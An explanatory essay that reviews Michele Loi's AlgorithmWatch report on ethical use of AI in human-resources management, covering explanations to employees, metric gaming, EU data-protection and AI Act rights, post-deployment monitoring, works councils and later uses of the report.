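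Loi hopes that concern for their reputation will lead vendors to seek such scrutiny, but leaves open whether legislation is needed as well. His definition of trustworthiness raises a further difficulty, because the user is the HR manager, and a tool could deserve her trust by saving her time and money while treating employees badly. Watchdogs would also have to assess the tool from the employees' side.

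AlgorithmWatch puts less weight on technical expertise. It argues that a system's purpose matters more than how it works, and that employees understand that purpose better than computer scientists do. In the advert case, employees could debate whether the firm should aim for the most clicks or for more women in programming, but they would still need someone to measure how often interested women see the advert.

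### When employees know the rule

Transparency can also backfire, because employees who know what a model measures may pursue the measure instead of doing good work. Loi gives the example of Italian universities, where the law made citation counts a condition for some promotions. Researchers' impact figures rose despite large funding cuts, because people adopted practices designed to raise them. In a company, a support worker who knows that the model counts closed tickets might split one problem into three tickets. The model's predictions would then get worse, because it was trained on data from people who had no reason to split tickets.

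The same explanation can therefore help an employee improve or teach her to game the system, depending largely on which factor the model rewards. If a promotion model rewards better English, and the job requires English, an employee who takes lessons becomes a better candidate. But if the model rewards the number of emails she sends, she will send more of them without becoming a better candidate.

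The first of Loi's two replies is that secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, because employees act on guesswork and "company myths" about what the system rewards. This is plausible, so an employer who wants to keep a model secret should compare the gaming it expects under transparency with the gaming it already has.

His second reply is that developers could use strategy-proof rules, an idea from game theory. Under such a rule, each employee does best by reporting her information truthfully, whatever everyone else does. For example, employees could choose their shifts one at a time, in an order drawn by lot. Each employee then does best by choosing her favourite of the remaining shifts.

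This works because employees want different shifts. It is much less useful for promotions, which nearly everyone wants, however well or badly they work. If the rule gives a better chance to people who report more experience, someone with less experience gains by exaggerating. To remove that temptation, the rule must give the honest and exaggerated reports the same chance, so it has to ignore anything that employees can misreport without being caught. An employer can verify experience, but then the checking, not the rule's design, prevents the lie.

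Strategy-proof rules also deal only with false reports. The support worker who splits her tickets reports nothing false, since she did close three tickets. To stop her, the employer needs a better measure of good support work, which game theory doesn't provide. Loi names no strategy-proof HR system in use, and the source he cites for the idea is missing from his reference list. His more practical advice is to vary the level of detail in explanations by audience and context, such as telling employees which features a model uses but not their exact weights.

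### The legal right to an explanation

In the EU, the GDPR limits employers' freedom to decide how much to reveal by giving people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice clarified this right in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, in a form she could understand.

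A complex formula would not be enough to explain a decision to the person affected, and neither would a detailed description of every step. But it might be enough to tell them how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The court wanted people to be able to contest decisions, and such an explanation may help them do that even if it describes a change they can't make. An employee can't undo a career break, but if she learns that she would have been promoted without it, she may have evidence of discrimination. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

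This right covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In an earlier case on credit scores (C-634/21), the court extended that category to include a score that someone else relies on heavily to make a decision. An employer may therefore still be subject to the rule if a manager makes the final decision but nearly always follows the software.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more ordinary HR decisions, once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. These systems include many tools for recruitment, promotion and dismissal. When an employer bases a decision on such a system's output, the employee can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

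Neither right would help the women in Loi's advert case much. They never saw the advert, so they have no reason to ask why they weren't shown it, and an explanation of one person's result would not show that interested men see it twice as often.

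## Monitoring the system, correcting decisions and enforcing the rules

Someone has to look for effects like those of the job advert once a system is in use because, Loi argues, laboratory tests can't reveal all of them beforehand. A model may have representative training data, good accuracy and a spread of errors that most people would call fair, but these qualities are all assessed using past data. In use, the model is applied to new employees, situations that nobody thought to test, and people who behave differently because they know their employer is measuring them. A model that retrains itself on the results of its own decisions is even harder to predict.

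In March 2020, the month Loi's study appeared, the pandemic sent many office workers home. A model trained on data from 2019 might have treated a sudden drop in an employee's badge use as a sign that she was about to resign. It could still have passed every test, because the 2019 data included no similar shift to working from home.

One of the guidelines Loi read, from the think tank Women Leading in AI, proposes regulating the use of AI the way governments regulate medicines. Loi takes this to mean that developers need to follow real outcomes and use them to improve the design. But a drug trial also compares patients who get the drug with patients who don't. If an employer introduces a scheduling tool in all its shops at once, it can see that sick leave rose afterwards, but not whether the tool was the cause. It would learn more by starting with half the shops, chosen at random.

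### Five steps after introduction

Loi wants employers to record high-stakes decisions they make with the help of predictions or recommendations. The records should include the employee data and the software used to produce each recommendation. He considers this realistic, provided the employer protects employees' privacy. Recording the software matters because a vendor may update it, and nobody could then reproduce an earlier score.

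Employers should also check whether the system helps or harms particular groups, such as non-native speakers or pregnant women. To do this they need to know who belongs to each group, which employees would often rather keep private. The software industry guideline that Loi quotes suggests collecting data on race, gender, ethnicity and religion or building accurate proxies for them. Loi asks for a mechanism that protects privacy but doesn't describe one. An outside body could perhaps hold the group data and give the employer only totals.

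Small numbers are another obstacle. Suppose a firm promotes 20% of eligible staff, and eight of those eligible are non-native speakers. Even if they have the same 20% chance as everyone else, the probability that none of the eight is promoted is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With 30 non-native speakers, it would be about 0.1%. Loi leaves the check to each organisation, but a small employer often can't tell bias from bad luck, whereas a vendor with hundreds of customers could pool their results.

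Loi wants employees to be able to correct errors in the data about them, a right he says data protection law already implies. He also wants them to be able to correct errors in the system's outputs, which is harder. If a model gives an employee a 70% chance of resigning and she stays, the prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, since 30% of people with that score should stay. Usually she can show only that an input was wrong, or that the employer used the score for something it doesn't measure. Correcting an input also achieves little unless the employer runs the model again and reconsiders the decision.

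Loi's list lets employees challenge only decisions that are "fully automated (if any)". Elsewhere he wants them to be able to contest any HR decision an employer makes with the aid of an algorithm. The broader version is far more useful, because he expects full automation to be very rare in HR. To use either version, employees have to know that software played a part in the decision. *Von der Risikobegrenzung zur Beteiligung* (Mollen and Hondrich, 2023) cites 2022 research in which one in three employees in Europe could not say whether they were subject to algorithmic management at work.

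The last step, redress, applies only when a whole subgroup seems to be at a systematic disadvantage. The employer should then set up a redress procedure or, better still, improve the group's results in the long term. Long-term improvement does not help someone who has already missed a promotion, and Loi asks only in his preparatory questions whether the employer can compensate an individual harmed by an inaccurate prediction.

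Loi thinks that labour law in most EU countries implies a right to redress, at least for formal employees, but that employees may struggle to prove algorithmic discrimination. EU law helps them somewhat, because once an employee presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But the best source of such facts would be the employer's own statistics on groups. An employer that compiles these statistics, as Loi advises, creates evidence that employees could use in court, so it has a reason not to compile them.

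### When human review is a formality

Loi makes two demands more firmly than the rest. Employers must not automate dismissals or pay cuts, or have a manager merely sign them off, and they should reconsider using a tool if the data show no benefit from it.

It is hard to tell whether a manager's review of the software's recommendations is merely formal. A manager who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be approving its recommendations without thought, or the software may nearly always be right. It helps to ask whether she has information that the software lacks, enough time to consider it, and the authority to disagree. An employer could also give her practice cases with deliberately bad recommendations and count how many she catches.

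The ban covers only serious penalties, and Loi's only examples are dismissal and pay cuts. He doesn't say whether it counts as a serious penalty when the software gives a shop assistant fewer hours, though she can lose as much money that way as through a pay cut.

Loi found it "difficult to conceive" of a use of AI in HR that would fully automate decisions, but he also mentioned software that assigns employees' holidays automatically. Amazon's automatic termination notices, which The Verge reported in 2019, are a more serious counterexample.

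The case doesn't fully refute Loi. Comparing a worker's output with a quota requires no machine learning, and Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the system. But an employer willing to automate dismissal notices with a simple rule might also do so with a learned one. And if supervisors rarely overrode the system, their review would be the kind of formality he objects to.

Amazon also called its criteria "entirely objective". AlgorithmWatch considers this ridiculous, because Amazon's managers had set the benchmarks. If a worker's right to challenge a decision covers only whether the system counted her parcels correctly, she cannot dispute the quota.

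The demand for evidence of benefit could affect more employers than the ban on automated dismissals, since most large firms in the survey that Berg and Johnston cite had not gained business value from AI and analytics. Loi says employers who lack the data to judge a tool's benefit should produce it. But he doesn't set a deadline, and an employer can "reconsider" a tool and then keep it. He also doesn't say who has to benefit, although he writes elsewhere that HR analytics should ideally benefit all employees, not only their employer. A scheduling tool that raises sales but makes shifts less predictable would pass if the employer counted only sales.

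### What employers are likely to accept

Loi doubts that two of the guidelines' main recommendations, the ones that would give outsiders the most influence, are realistic in HR. One is that employers open a technical interface through which researchers could query the algorithm. Loi thinks employers are unlikely to help people who may publicly call their software discriminatory. The other is an independent ethics process, which he considers acceptable in medicine but "quite radical" and probably too expensive in HR.

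Loi's conclusion nevertheless contains softer versions of both, since it suggests audits by researchers only "if possible" and allows an internal ethics board. This is not quite a contradiction, because a single audit on agreed terms exposes an employer less than permanent access does. But Loi expects employers to keep researchers out to protect their reputations, and hopes vendors will seek auditors for the same reason. Both could happen if vendors choose their own auditors and publish only the good results, but that would give employees little protection.

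Loi would not have the board review every decision made with AI, because he questions how its work would then differ from that of HR experts. It would meet to plan a system's introduction, decide what would make the system fair and intelligible, and specify how to monitor it. Ideally, an internal board would also include an outside expert on AI ethics. A large company could afford such a board, but most of its members would depend on the employer for their jobs, and Loi doesn't say that it could stop a project.

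Loi later worked on a tool that offers a way to decide which systems need the closest examination. He and three colleagues at AlgorithmWatch published it in 2021 as an impact assessment tool for public authorities. Officials use one checklist to identify the ethical issues a system raises, then a second to write a transparency report on them. An ethics board could adapt the tool to HR.

### Who makes employers comply

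Most of Loi's advice works only if employers choose to follow it, and he leaves open whether legislation is needed. AlgorithmWatch is more sceptical, writing that companies may rarely be willing to give up the advantages they expect from people analytics. In its position paper, AlgorithmWatch combines Loi's ethics with Wedde's legal analysis and makes demands of vendors, works councils and legislators as well as employers.

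Vendors should hire people who can judge whether an algorithm is fair and intelligible, have outsiders validate their methods, and develop ways to explain their systems to employees and works councils. Works councils should insist on information while the employer is still planning a system, because their rights are harder to enforce once it is running. They also need a basic understanding of the technology or access to experts.

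German works councils already have considerable powers. The employer must inform them about planned systems and needs their consent to guidelines for selecting staff. They also have a say in whether and how technology for monitoring behaviour or performance is introduced, and a conciliation board can settle disputes over this. The Federal Labour Court applies this right to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. AlgorithmWatch wanted parliament to write that interpretation into the statute. Otherwise a council might discover the monitoring only after the system had been introduced, when it would be practically impossible to get a court to stop it quickly.

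The works councils' right covers monitoring technology but not data protection as such, and Wedde called for a separate right to cover that. Most German workplaces, especially small ones, have no works council.

AlgorithmWatch also wanted a law that would let employers use only systems that they understand in detail and can have adapted. The employer, rather than its employees, would then have to deal with a vendor's secrecy. AlgorithmWatch wanted courts to exclude evidence that employers obtain by breaking data protection or labour law. Without such a rule, an employer can monitor staff unlawfully and still use the results to defend a dismissal. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court confirmed that employers can generally rely on footage from open video surveillance that shows deliberate misconduct, even if the surveillance broke data protection rules.

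To help councils use their right to information, AlgorithmWatch wrote a guide with Sebastian Stiller, a mathematician at TU Braunschweig. Its 20 questions cover what the software predicts or decides, how it reaches its results, how the vendor ensures quality, and how the company uses it. A council can ask, for example, what data the developers trained the model on, who sets the targets and whether anyone can correct automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch argues that employees have an ethical right to the answers, and very probably a legal one.

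Vendors can answer the questions without revealing source code or training data, which avoids long disputes over trade secrets. But the council then has to trust the vendor's answers, and a description of a test is weaker evidence than the test itself. None of the 20 questions covers results from the system's use, such as its effects on different groups. The guide is therefore more useful before an employer introduces a system than for the monitoring that Loi wants afterwards.

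### What has become law

Germany has partly met one of these demands. Since the Works Constitution Act was amended in June 2021, a works council that has to assess AI no longer needs to prove that it requires an outside expert. AlgorithmWatch had asked for this, but it also wanted councils to choose the expert without the employer's influence. Councils still have to agree on the expert and the fee with the employer, or go to court. The government had announced plans for a rule on experts in November 2018, well before the project's papers appeared, so the change is not evidence that the papers influenced the law.

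Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, employers who use a high-risk HR system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and tell workers' representatives and affected employees about it before using it. Employers who breach these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a large company the higher limit applies. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027.

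The Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers only digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to end a worker's contract or close her account. If a platform's evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which can mean changing the system or dropping it. This requirement is firmer than Loi's request that employers reconsider a tool. Workers' representatives can also choose their own expert, and platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for one if the cost is proportionate.

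| Loi's step | AI Act, for employers using high-risk HR systems | Platform Work Directive, for labour platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Record high-stakes decisions | Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Give written reasons for serious decisions |
| Check effects on groups | Monitor for risks; most private employers need not assess the effect on fundamental rights | Evaluate the effects of decisions, including on equal treatment, at least every two years |
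| Let employees correct data | Left to the GDPR | Left to the GDPR |
| Let employees challenge decisions | Explain the system's role in certain decisions, with no right to a new decision | Review a decision on request and reply within two weeks |
| Provide redress | Employees can complain to the supervisory authority | Correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights or, if that is impossible, pay compensation |

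A warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software therefore has weaker protection than a delivery rider. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general. There is no evidence that Loi's report influenced either EU law.

### How others have used the report

The Hans Böckler Foundation published a German edition, Loi's *People Analytics muss den Menschen zugutekommen* (2021), in its series of studies. The German text has the same four recommendations and still describes AI in HR as in its infancy. The foundation's newsletter, Böckler Impuls, had already covered the project, but its article *Betriebsräte brauchen mehr Rechte* (2020) is about Wedde's legal opinion and doesn't mention Loi.

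In July 2023 the German parliament's technology assessment office summarised Loi's advice in a briefing on people analytics. The briefing listed company ethics boards, employee involvement, training and monitoring, but left out redress and the limit on dismissals. It did not endorse his recommendations, which it presented alongside guidelines from the employers' side.

Those guidelines come from an ethics advisory board on HR technology that Germany's association of HR managers started and on which the DGB is also represented. The ten guidelines cover topics such as transparency, data handling and leaving the final decision to a human. This last idea resembles Loi's demand for genuine human review, but many other AI guidelines contain it too, so the resemblance doesn't show that the board drew on his work.

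Direct responses to Loi's report from unions or digital-rights groups are hard to find, apart from AlgorithmWatch's own publications. AlgorithmWatch CH, its Swiss branch, describes its work with the union syndicom from November 2022 to April 2024 in *Project "Analytics for the People?"*. The description doesn't mention Loi, but it distinguishes intrinsic values such as justice from procedural ones such as transparency, much as he does. The project's demands are mainly about enforcement: sanctions for employers, access to outside experts, and a right for employees and unions to sue collectively. Members of Switzerland's National Council took up the demands in the winter session of 2023. Collective lawsuits would be useful in cases like Loi's job advert, where no single employee may notice the harm.

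Mollen and Hondrich, writing at AlgorithmWatch, don't cite Loi either, but they challenge his kind of approach. They regard ethical principles and risk rules as a necessary safety net that still leaves the employer to decide what a system is for. They think employees should help shape the system at every stage, from defining the problem and collecting data to training the model, putting it into use and retraining it. Loi also wants employers to involve employees, but mostly by asking for their opinions.

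One of Mollen and Hondrich's examples is a system that takes over a company's internal job market. Managers in different departments used to know how the company filled posts, and employees could learn from them what their own skills were worth. Once a single system holds that knowledge, employees may find it harder to negotiate fair pay, even if every match is accurate and unbiased. Loi's five steps would probably not reveal this problem, because they are designed to find errors and groups that do worse than others. Mollen and Hondrich want employees to raise the problem before anyone builds the system. They acknowledge that employees' representatives would need training in the basics of machine learning, and want public policy to help fund it.
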